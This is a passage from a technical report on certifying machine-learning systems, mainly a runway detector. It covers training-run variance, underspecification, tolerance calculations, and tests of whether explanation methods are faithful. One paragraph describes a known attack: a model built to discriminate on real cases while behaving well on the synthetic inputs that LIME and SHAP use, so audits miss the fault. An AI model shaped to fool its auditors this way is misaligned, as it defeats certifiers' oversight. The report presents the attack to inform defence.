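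To limit leakage, Saralajew and colleagues made each concept score depend on only a 33-by-33-pixel patch. The accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, though the change of network may explain part of the drop. In one of the common models, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Claims that readable image models lose little accuracy therefore need to be checked for leakage.

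Leakage also makes human corrections unreliable. If the runway detector's "painted stripes" score partly encoded the brightness of the sky, an engineer who corrected the score could make the final answer worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can reduce the accuracy of leaky models.

One remedy for leakage is to use yes-or-no concepts and train the last step separately. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), this makes leakage much less likely but significantly reduces accuracy. A specification can also include leakage tests. In one test from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), engineers replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. Accuracy should stay the same or rise, and a fall suggests that the last step was using something other than the concepts. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless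 when the list of concepts is incomplete, but they want developers to identify it before crediting the concepts.

The labels are expensive too. With ten concepts, the runway team would need 280,000 labels for its 28,000 training pictures.

### Readers who make mistakes

People can also misuse a model they understand. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that behaved identically but differed in how much of their workings was visible. People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

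Better presentation may reduce this problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the mistake more obvious, though the researchers call this experiment exploratory. Another reply is that developers and certifiers can study the model beforehand, with more time and expertise, so pilots don't have to read it in flight. A regulator should still test whether these reviewers find faults that engineers have planted in the model.

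They also need to know the subject. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement errors. For example, a vibration limit of 8 mm/s might look sensible but come from one workshop's faulty sensor.

### What regulators could demand

Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from a model anyone can copy. She therefore considers two possible rules, the stricter of which would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Rudin and colleagues would allow exceptions, such as when building a readable model is impractical.

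Under the weaker rule, a company that introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate readable models are. This would fit easily into a training specification and work for images as well as tables. The runway team could train a concept bottleneck model on the same pictures and apply the same limit of 44 misses. If that model missed 41 runways, compared with run 7's 37, the team would have to explain why it still wanted the opaque detector. If the model missed 400, the certifier would have a good reason to accept the opaque detector.

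## How much repeated training runs differ, and whether it affects safety

The runway team trained its detector ten times with different random seeds and chose run 7. If the other nine detectors are just as safe, a certifier can accept a retrained detector that matches run 7 within a set tolerance, and identical weights matter mainly for catching false records. If some of the nine have dangerous faults that run 7 lacks, the specification leaves the detector's safety partly dependent on the seed.

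### Early measurements

For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained six image classifiers in sets of 16 runs, keeping the data, settings and machine the same within each set. The accuracy of one small network for reading handwritten digits ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% because four of its runs learned almost nothing. Another network's accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 98.6%. One of its runs failed on an entire digit, which by itself lowers accuracy by about ten points.

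Those runs used different seeds. Even with fixed seeds, rounding and similar effects caused the accuracy of a larger network, which sorted pictures into 100 classes, to vary from 77.3% to 80.2%. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% didn't know about such variation or were unsure of it.

Accuracy on individual classes varied much more than overall accuracy. Across the same 16 fixed-seed runs, accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. Pham and colleagues warn that a self-driving car's classifier this unstable on pedestrians could endanger people even if its overall accuracy hardly varied.

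But the test had only 21 camels, so the two figures correspond to 8 and 19 correct answers. If each run has a 65% chance of recognising each camel, independently, its score has a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the best and worst of 16 runs are typically 37 points apart. The 52-point gap is also the widest among 100 classes and 11 combinations of software, so chance could account for much of it. Pham and colleagues reply that the other classes had similarly few pictures, but this only means that those classes' scores are noisy too.

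Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* ten times. With ten classes, a common image network's overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.17 percentage points across runs, but the standard deviation for its least stable class was four times as large. With 100 classes, the standard deviation for the least stable class was 23 times that of overall accuracy.

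Scores for small classes also vary more by chance. A score based on a tenth of the pictures varies about three times as much (√10) as the overall score, and one based on a hundredth varies ten times as much. The factor of four is therefore unremarkable. The factor of 23 is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the largest of a hundred figures. In a test on photographs of faces, the rate at which the network overlooked an attribute varied 4.6 times as much for men as overall. Men made up about 6% of the training pictures with that attribute, and if their share of the test pictures was similar, chance would give a factor of about four.

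Comparing models' predictions image by image reveals instability better than comparing their overall accuracy. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports standard deviations in accuracy of 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points across repeated runs, but pairs of models trained with the same recipe disagreed on 5.5% to 24.9% of their predictions.

### How much of the variation is luck

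A detector can score well because it is accurate in general or because it happened to get the hard test pictures right. To separate these two causes, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points and a gap of 1.4 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

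Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into halves to check whether some runs had produced better models, which should do well on both. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

The explanation is that each hard picture works like a separate coin toss. One test picture came out right in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would come out right in 22.0% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.8%. If a share εᵢ of runs gets picture i wrong, and the errors are independent, then for n pictures:

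variance of the test error = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that the models' true accuracy on new pictures of the same kind had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

For problems with two classes, the formula simplifies to

variance of the test error ≈ error rate / 2n

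provided that the runs' votes are calibrated. For the runway detector, calibrated votes would mean that if 30% of runs report a runway in each of a group of pictures, about 30% of those pictures show one. A miss rate of 1.0% on 4,000 runway pictures then gives a standard deviation of √(0.01/8,000), or 0.11 points, even if all the detectors are equally good. This is only a rough guide, because the formula covers all errors and not just misses, and counting runway pictures five times in the loss would disturb the calibration.

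Jordan's result has exceptions. Networks that trained for only four passes through the data differed in true accuracy by about half a point. After *fine-tuning* (further training on a narrower task), one large language model's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs. The most important exception for safety is unfamiliar inputs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on photographs, and the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on photographs but 0.257 points on sketches.

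### Current models

Recent studies mostly confirm that averages are stable once training is complete. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. One image classifier averaged 91.2% accuracy, and its best and worst runs were 1.2 points apart, compared with 11 points when training stopped after ten passes over the data. Larger models weren't consistently more stable, and among the image classifiers, higher average accuracy didn't reliably go with a smaller spread.

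Modern object detectors in *Order Matters* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 points over three seeds. Robot-control models in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) varied more, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points over five seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated the training of a language model with three billion weights. The model's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, but its scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points.

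Some runs still go wrong. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes, and identified several outliers. Fine-tuning also remains less predictable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied more between three fine-tunings of a model with 35 billion weights than it did with any change of data or recipe the researchers tried. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, so the spread on one measure is a poor guide to the spread on another. Safety behaviour can vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small model gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

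Small tests can exaggerate these differences. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm that succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with one seed and in none with another. With more training data, the second seed did better than the first, but its score fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 when the researchers retested it six days later.

### Equal on the usual test, different elsewhere

The best-known argument that run-to-run variation affects safety is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. These models may still behave differently once deployed, because neither the training data nor the usual test favours one over another.

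To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in random seeds or starting weights and gave them *stress tests*, which use unusual inputs or check for particular shortcuts.

| Task | Models | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 50 | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.11 points | Heavily pixelated pictures: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
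| The same task, with a much larger network | 30 | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.09 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

D'Amour and colleagues also tested two medical systems, training ten models of each. The models for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs performed similarly to one another on pictures from the four types of camera in their training data, but differed more on pictures from a fifth type. There were only 287 test pictures from the fifth type, but a statistical test suggested that the small number didn't explain the difference. The evidence was weaker for the models of skin conditions. Their accuracy seemed to vary more than chance would predict for one of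 the four skin types checked, and the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

A model's rank on the standard test usually poorly predicted its rank on the stress tests. A team that keeps the run with the best standard test score is therefore choosing almost at random among models that may perform quite differently on images from an unfamiliar camera.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports an even larger contrast in speech recognition. Six training runs with different seeds gave word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on recordings from another source. The second set was also harder, which explains part of the difference. A model with four times as many weights in its main component still had a spread of 0.06 points on the first set and 2.66 on the second.

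Jordan's findings largely agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Both studies found no more variation on ordinary photographs than randomly distributed errors would produce, but much more on unfamiliar pictures. The remaining question for each application is how often the system will meet conditions unlike its training data. The operational design domain is supposed to keep the runway detector out of such conditions, but it may omit some that nobody thought to list, such as a scratched lens or a new kind of runway paint.

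### Rare and dangerous cases

A rare condition has little influence on an average. Suppose wet runways in low sun make up 1% of the runway pictures. If one detector misses 5% of them and another misses 20%, but the two perform equally on the other pictures, their overall miss rates differ by only 0.15 percentage points. An engineer who looked only at the overall rates would probably attribute the difference to chance.

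Independent errors don't make the models interchangeable either. Chance during training determines whether a detector will recognise a given hard image, but once frozen, the detector gives the same answer for that image every time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) makes this point about an aircraft braking system that reads runway signs. A frozen model's failure rate depends entirely on which inputs it receives. If 64% of training runs miss a particular runway in evening light, then 64% of the detectors that the specification could produce would miss it every such evening, even if they all had the same average failure rate.

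Ten pictures taken within a second are almost identical, so a detector that misses the first will often miss the rest. This makes ten misses in a row far more likely than the 1 in 10²⁰ chance that would apply if each picture had an independent 1% chance of a miss. The team therefore can't use the average miss rate to work out whether the detector meets the specification's limit on consecutive misses, and must test that limit separately.

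Dangerous events are also so rare that differences between models are hard to measure. *MOVER* (2026) reports 29 collisions for one version of a driving planner and 18 for another, in 15,357 checks each. Even if the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least that wide would occur about 14% of the time. *PRISM* (2026) compares its driving models mainly by the average error in the planned path, because collision rates varied so much between runs. This is reasonable for comparing research methods, but a certifier must still consider collisions, even though they are hard to measure.

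The differences between repeated training runs are sometimes obvious. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), catastrophe rates for systems that learned simulated driving by trial and error ranged from 8% to 50% on the easiest setting, depending on the random seed.

### A tolerance calculation for the runway detector

Suppose the team trains 20 detectors that differ only in their seeds. (The figures are invented.) On the 4,000 runway test pictures, their miss rates average 1.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The requirement is 1.5%. The team wants an upper limit that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all the detectors this specification could produce would stay below:

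upper limit = average + k × standard deviation

If the team knew the true average and standard deviation, k would be 1.645, the usual value for 95% of a normal distribution. Because the team has only estimates, k has to be larger, and it grows quickly as the number of runs falls. For 20 runs, k is about 2.40, so the limit is 1.0 + 2.40 × 0.15 = 1.36%, which meets the specification. With the same average and standard deviation from only five runs, k is about 4.20 and the limit is 1.63%, which does not meet it.

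| Runs | k | Upper limit | Result | Largest standard deviation that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.20 | 1.63% | Fails | 0.12 points |
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.44% | Passes | 0.17 points |
| 20 | 2.40 | 1.36% | Passes | 0.21 points |

The first row differs because five runs give too little information about the spread, not because the detectors are worse. The team's existing requirement, that ten runs each miss at most 1.5%, is weaker than it looks. If all ten pass, the team can say with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of possible detectors would pass, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

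The calculation assumes that the miss rates follow a normal distribution. In Coakley and Gundersen's experiments, the results of 12 of 28 sets of image classifiers departed from a normal distribution, mostly mildly, as did those of 59 of 94 sets of forecasting models, often by more. Image classifiers trained from scratch also averaged one unusually bad run per 100, while a normal distribution would give about 0.35 by the same definition. The team could avoid the assumption by training 59 detectors and requiring all of them to pass. If more than 5% of possible detectors would fail, the chance of all 59 passing would be less than 5% (0.95⁵⁹). At 2 hours and 35 minutes each, the 59 runs would take a little over six days on one processor.

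The calculation also leaves out several sources of error. All 20 detectors are tested on the same 4,000 pictures, so if these are easy, every detector looks too good, and adding runs doesn't fix this. If about half of the misses come from pictures that nearly every run gets wrong, the choice of pictures adds an uncertainty of roughly 0.11 points to the average. In the other direction, Jordan's formula suggests that luck alone would produce a spread of 0.11 points and that the true spread is about 0.10 rather than 0.15 (√(0.15² − 0.11²)). The two errors roughly cancel here, but the team can't rely on that in other cases.

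A small spread also doesn't rule out a shared fault. All 20 detectors learned from the same 310 mislabelled evening pictures, and might agree closely because they make the same mistake. The 1.36% also doesn't apply to conditions missing from the test, or to each condition separately. Suppose the detectors miss an average of 2% of the 400 low-sun runways, and the specification allows 3%. Luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 points and an upper limit of 3.2%, so the detectors would fail the specification even if they were all equally good. With 1,600 low-sun pictures, the standard deviation from luck would be only 0.25 points, and the upper limit could fall to 2.6%. For rare conditions, the team may gain more from extra test pictures than from extra training runs.

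### Picking the best run

Suppose the team tests ten of these detectors and reports only the lowest miss rate. If the measured miss rates average 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the lowest of ten will typically be about 0.77%. If the true miss rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 points, that detector's miss rate on new pictures will average about 0.90%. If the detectors don't truly differ, as Jordan's results nearly imply for ordinary image networks, it will average 1.0%, and the improvement is entirely luck. With 100 seeds, the lowest measured miss rate would be about 0.62%.

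The runway specification avoids this by using the validation set to choose a run and then testing only that run. Selection may still bring a small real improvement, and the test score stays unbiased because the test images were not used to make the choice. Training several models and choosing one is sensible when the true differences between runs are large, as with unstable fine-tuning.

A specification that lets a team choose among training runs should fix the runs, seeds and selection data in advance, as the runway specification does. It should also require the team to report every run, including failures. Otherwise a team could discard four broken runs out of 16 and describe its training as stable. The team should report the chosen run's test score with the average and spread of all the runs, since the score describes the detector in the aircraft and the average and spread describe what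 retraining is likely to produce.

The selection rule could also be better. The runway team picks the run with the lowest overall validation miss rate, which may have little to do with how well a detector works in glare or with a dirty lens. Choosing the run with the best result in its worst condition would make more sense, but the validation set has only about 200 runways in low sun. Without more validation pictures, the team would again be selecting mostly for luck.

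### What the evidence means for the four views

The evidence supports EASA's request for retraining with changed data and seeds, because the spread between runs is a property of the training process that can't be measured from one frozen model. But a process that produces ten detectors with nearly equal miss rates may still be underspecified, so people who favour process control should require stress tests on several runs, with limits on both the worst result and the average.

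D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result applies to an individual trained model, not to its architecture or learning algorithm. This is a good reason to verify the finished model. If the model from run 7 passes a thorough test in glare, it matters little to the pilot that the one from run 4 would have failed. Differences between runs become important when the manufacturer retrains, especially under one of the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

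Repeating a training run exactly gives no information about the other models that the same specification could produce. To find out whether those models would also be safe, an engineer has to retrain with a different seed. Zhuang and colleagues call deterministic tools critical for AI safety, but this limitation makes the evidence for exact repetition weaker than its supporters suggest.

Some readable models differ little between training runs. When Jordan repeatedly trained a simple linear model, its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 points, because its loss has a single lowest point that every run approaches. Other readable models can differ more because of the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues see this effect as closely related to underspecification. But an expert can read two equally accurate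 decision trees and reject the one with an implausible rule, whereas the team can find such a difference between two opaque runway detectors only if someone thinks of the right test.

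## Whether explanations are usable as safety evidence

Engineers can't write a test for a fault that nobody has imagined. They hope explanations will reveal such faults, for example by showing that a runway detector responds to the grass beside the runway. But a certifier who accepts an explanation as evidence needs some reason to believe it accurately describes what the network does.

### How the main methods work

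A *saliency map* scores each part of a picture for its influence on a model's answer. The simplest way to make one is to cover each part in turn and see how the answer changes. Cima and colleagues slid a plain rectangle over pictures of helicopters and recorded how far an aircraft detector's probability fell. If covering one patch lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, that patch scores 0.55.

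Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the network's score S changes as a pixel gets brighter. The gradient can be zero even for a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness x until x reaches 1, and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, but the score would drop by 1 if the pixel were black. *Integrated Gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline picture x̄ to the real one:

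contribution = (x − x̄) × average of ∂S/∂x along the path

With a black baseline (x̄ = 0), the average slope is 1/3 and the contribution is 1. With a grey baseline (x̄ = 1), the contribution is 0. The choice of baseline therefore changes the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an all-zero baseline as almost always wrong for pictures and favours a blurred or average picture as the baseline.

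*LIME* approximates the network near a single input with a simpler model. It divides a picture into patches, greys out random combinations of them, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, using only a few patches so that a person can read the result. The engineer has to decide how far from the original picture the approximation should hold, and a wider range usually means a worse fit.

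*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Suppose an opaque model uses two readings to estimate the probability that an aircraft engine will need repair (the figures are invented). The estimate is 10% with neither reading, 30% with vibration alone, 20% with oil temperature alone and 70% with both. Vibration adds 20 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. Oil temperature adds 10 or 40, so its value is 25. Together they account for the full 60-point rise.

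A model can't run with a reading missing, so the software must fill it in, usually with values from other engines. If it draws on all engines, it may combine violent vibration with cool oil, which never happens. If it draws only on engines with the same level of vibration, the vibration-only figure might be 50% instead of 30%. With the other figures unchanged, vibration would then get 45 points and oil temperature 15. For a model with d inputs, an exact calculation also needs 2^(d−1) combinations per input, or 524,288 per input when there are 20, so the SHAP software often uses random samples instead.

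Engineers can study a model as a whole by generating *maximally activating inputs*. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels to make one unit or output as active as possible. When Cima and colleagues did this for their detector's "background" class, the image still contained a small shape like a helicopter, because other parts of the detector had influenced it. Different settings produce different images, and people tend to present the ones that make most sense to them.

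Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-describes a layer's activity using a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. If h is the layer's activity and ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, training minimises

(size of h − ĥ)² + α × penalty for active features

Some versions simply keep the k most active features. Engineers then study the inputs that activate each feature and give it a name.

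### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of saliency maps that researchers still use. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks whether the maps change. A map that stays the same can't show what the network has learned. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

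Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from the network's last convolutional layer, passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to give cleaner maps, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions no longer matched the original.

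Later work showed that the result depends on how researchers run the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained each network to respond to only one of them, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version. The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after the researchers randomised the weights, which suggests that it hardly depended on them. But the most important tenth of its patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out another common measure because similarity scores can stay high when the outlines in a picture survive the randomisation.

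A method that passes these tests depends on the weights, but its explanations may still be wrong. A harder test is to plant a known fault and see whether the method finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks trained to rely on artificial marks or other artefacts in the pictures. The methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to artefacts that the network didn't use. These results suggest that engineers can't rely on such methods to find faults they haven't already thought of.

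Comparing importance maps statistically may work better than looking at them one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds up importance over regions of many pictures and correlates the results between networks. Its main correlations stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks with other seeds. Sarpong and Commey caution that planted-fault tests are informative only if the planted fault resembles the one engineers worry about.

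A dishonest manufacturer could also build a model whose explanations hide its faults. LIME and some versions of SHAP test a model on unrealistic inputs, such as pictures with grey patches. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on artificial ones, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. A certifier who doesn't trust the manufacturer therefore can't rely on such explanations alone.

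### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the most important words.

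For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the regions they ranked. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no correlation). Two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these conflicts are not errors, because the methods measure different things. For example, vibration can correctly get 35 points under one treatment of missing readings and 45 under another. They advise engineers to check that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat missing inputs alike and use enough samples. A difference counts as real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

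That advice is sound, but someone still has to decide which question matters for safety. For the runway detector, that question might be whether its output would change if the grass looked different. Engineers should replace the grass with other realistic grass, because a black patch would test the detector on an input it will never receive in operation. Another remedy, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. But two methods can agree on a wrong explanation, so a certifier shouldn't give a manufacturer credit for agreement obtained this way.

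### Explanations after retraining

Some explanations change even when nobody retrains the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one loan refusal twice, using the same model and method. The first run attributed the refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. The second attributed it to savings, the current account and credit history. The explanations differed because the software had drawn different random samples to fill in missing inputs.

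Fixing the explanation method's random seed would make two runs match, but only by repeating one arbitrary explanation. It is better to use more samples or to report how much the explanation varies over several runs, though this can take a lot of computing time. In one of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups, a single run explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a GPU.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally had a larger effect than the explanation method's sampling on small datasets, and a smaller effect on large ones. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), changing the model's seed altered the importance scores far more than changing the explanation method's seed.

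*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) reported the best-known early figures on how consistent explanations are when a model is retrained. Explanations of networks retrained with different seeds or data orders were about 33% consistent on average, compared with 94% for support vector machines.

The 33% probably exaggerates the problem. Watson and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of two networks an explanation came from, and counted explanations as inconsistent if the classifier succeeded. For one pair of digit-reading networks it was right 97.3% of the time, which gives

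consistency = 1 − 2 × (0.973 − 0.5) ≈ 0.05

A classifier can succeed by detecting a small but consistent difference that no engineer would care about. The researchers also measured the classifier's accuracy on the same explanations they had used to train it, which tends to overstate it.

Recent studies still find substantial differences between networks' explanations. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks in each of several settings and compared explanations only where two networks gave the same answer. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement about the most important inputs more than changing the data order did. On images, the source of randomness mattered less.

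Coarse explanations change less than detailed ones when a model is retrained. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) retrained networks that plan vehicle routes, using four seeds for each. The most influential stop was the same in two versions of a network only about half the time, but the most influential kind of information was the same in 63% to 99% of cases.

Changing the type of model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions on tabular data. In 35.4% of pairs, the two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Agreement was strong within a family, such as tree-based models, and much weaker between trees and linear models. If a manufacturer switches families, the certifier should ask for new explanations even if every prediction stays the same.

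The explanation methods may still be faithful despite these differences. Two detectors may use different evidence, one the painted stripes and the other the runway's edges, and a faithful method should then give different maps. Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A method that returned the output of an edge detector would give the same map for every seed, but it would be useless because it ignores the model's weights. Engineers therefore have to test whether a method depends on the weights before they count its stability in its favor.

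### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

With sparse autoencoders, the explanation comes from training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept a language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar incoming weights and similar outgoing weights (a cosine of at least 0.7 for each). Only 30% of features were shared for a model with eight billion weights and an autoencoder with 131,000 features, and 42% for a smaller model and autoencoder. Even with nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder had evidently missed features that engineers could have understood.

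In later results, the share of features that match between seeds depends heavily on the number of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% matched in autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54.5% matched in those with 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used 15 features, 93.3% matched on average.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give the most thorough reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on the same small language model and found that a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time on average, though most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

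As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the network's activity from one seed to the next, so they weren't just noise. But each autoencoder divided that activity up differently, just as two mapmakers could describe the same field using north and east, or northeast and northwest. An engineer can therefore trust a finding about a group of features more than one about a single feature.

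These experiments concern language models, so they give only indirect evidence about a small camera network. But they are enough to show that a single autoencoder can't support a claim such as "the detector has no feature for grass", because training with another seed might have produced that feature.

### Asking for explanation and reproduction together

If a certifier requires a team to reproduce a model bit for bit, the team can also reproduce its explanations exactly by fixing the explanation method's software, settings and seed. Matching explanations confirm the record of how they were produced, but they are not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

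If the certifier accepts reproduction within tolerance, there is little reason to require the same maps from every run. Applying the runway specification's explainability limit to all ten runs is more useful. At least 475 of each run's 500 maps must meet that limit. If nine runs pass but only 410 maps from run 4 meet the limit, the team has found a difference that might not have been visible in the miss rates.

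The specification can also make explanations easier to compare. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes using the same list of concepts, the same baseline and the same way of adding up contributions in every training run. Engineers can then directly compare the weights a concept has in two runs, even if those weights differ. The runway detector's 64 regional scores allow the same comparison.

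### The dispute over safety arguments

*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanations can't justify trusting a model's decision about an individual patient, and calls for rigorous validation instead. A map of a brain scan might highlight the area where a stroke occurred without showing whether the model responded to damaged tissue or to a flaw in the image, and a doctor may assume it was the damaged tissue. Testing the model on scans from other hospitals would show more directly whether it works.

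Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) take a more favourable view in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They say explanations can support a safety argument but aren't sufficient by themselves. For instance, a manufacturer might claim that its model relies on medically relevant inputs and offer importance scores as part of the evidence.

These positions conflict less than they seem. Ghassemi and colleagues worry mainly about doctors using an explanation to judge a single decision, while a safety argument uses explanations to examine the model before anyone relies on it. EASA also separates explanations for development and investigation from those for operational use. The two sides still disagree about how much weight to give an explanation that reveals no problems.

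Explanations have helped expose real faults. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia-detection models that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from metal tokens that radiologists place in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped the models score reasonably well, but they did worse at hospitals outside the training data. Validation at other hospitals could reveal this drop, and a saliency map could then suggest the cause.

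Other cases are weaker evidence. One well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, but the researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures that would cause this. Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, perhaps because the helicopters in its training data had a cone-shaped part below the rotor. They present this as the kind of fault that explanations can identify, but the wrong answer was visible without an explanation.

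People can draw the wrong conclusions from explanations. In a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants failed to identify defective models from saliency maps and relied mostly on the models' predictions. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could persuade users to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved the conflicts, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission that the person didn't know.

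Cima and colleagues suggest treating explanations like tests, in which engineers start by suspecting that the model uses its data wrongly and try to gather enough evidence to reject that suspicion. How much a clean result should reassure them depends on how often the method finds real faults. Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 20% chance that a detector relies on a shortcut, and that the method raises a false alarm for 10% of sound detectors. If the method finds 90% of shortcuts, a clean result lowers the 20% to about 3%. If it finds only 30%, a clean result lowers the 20% to about 16%.

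### What a requirement can demand

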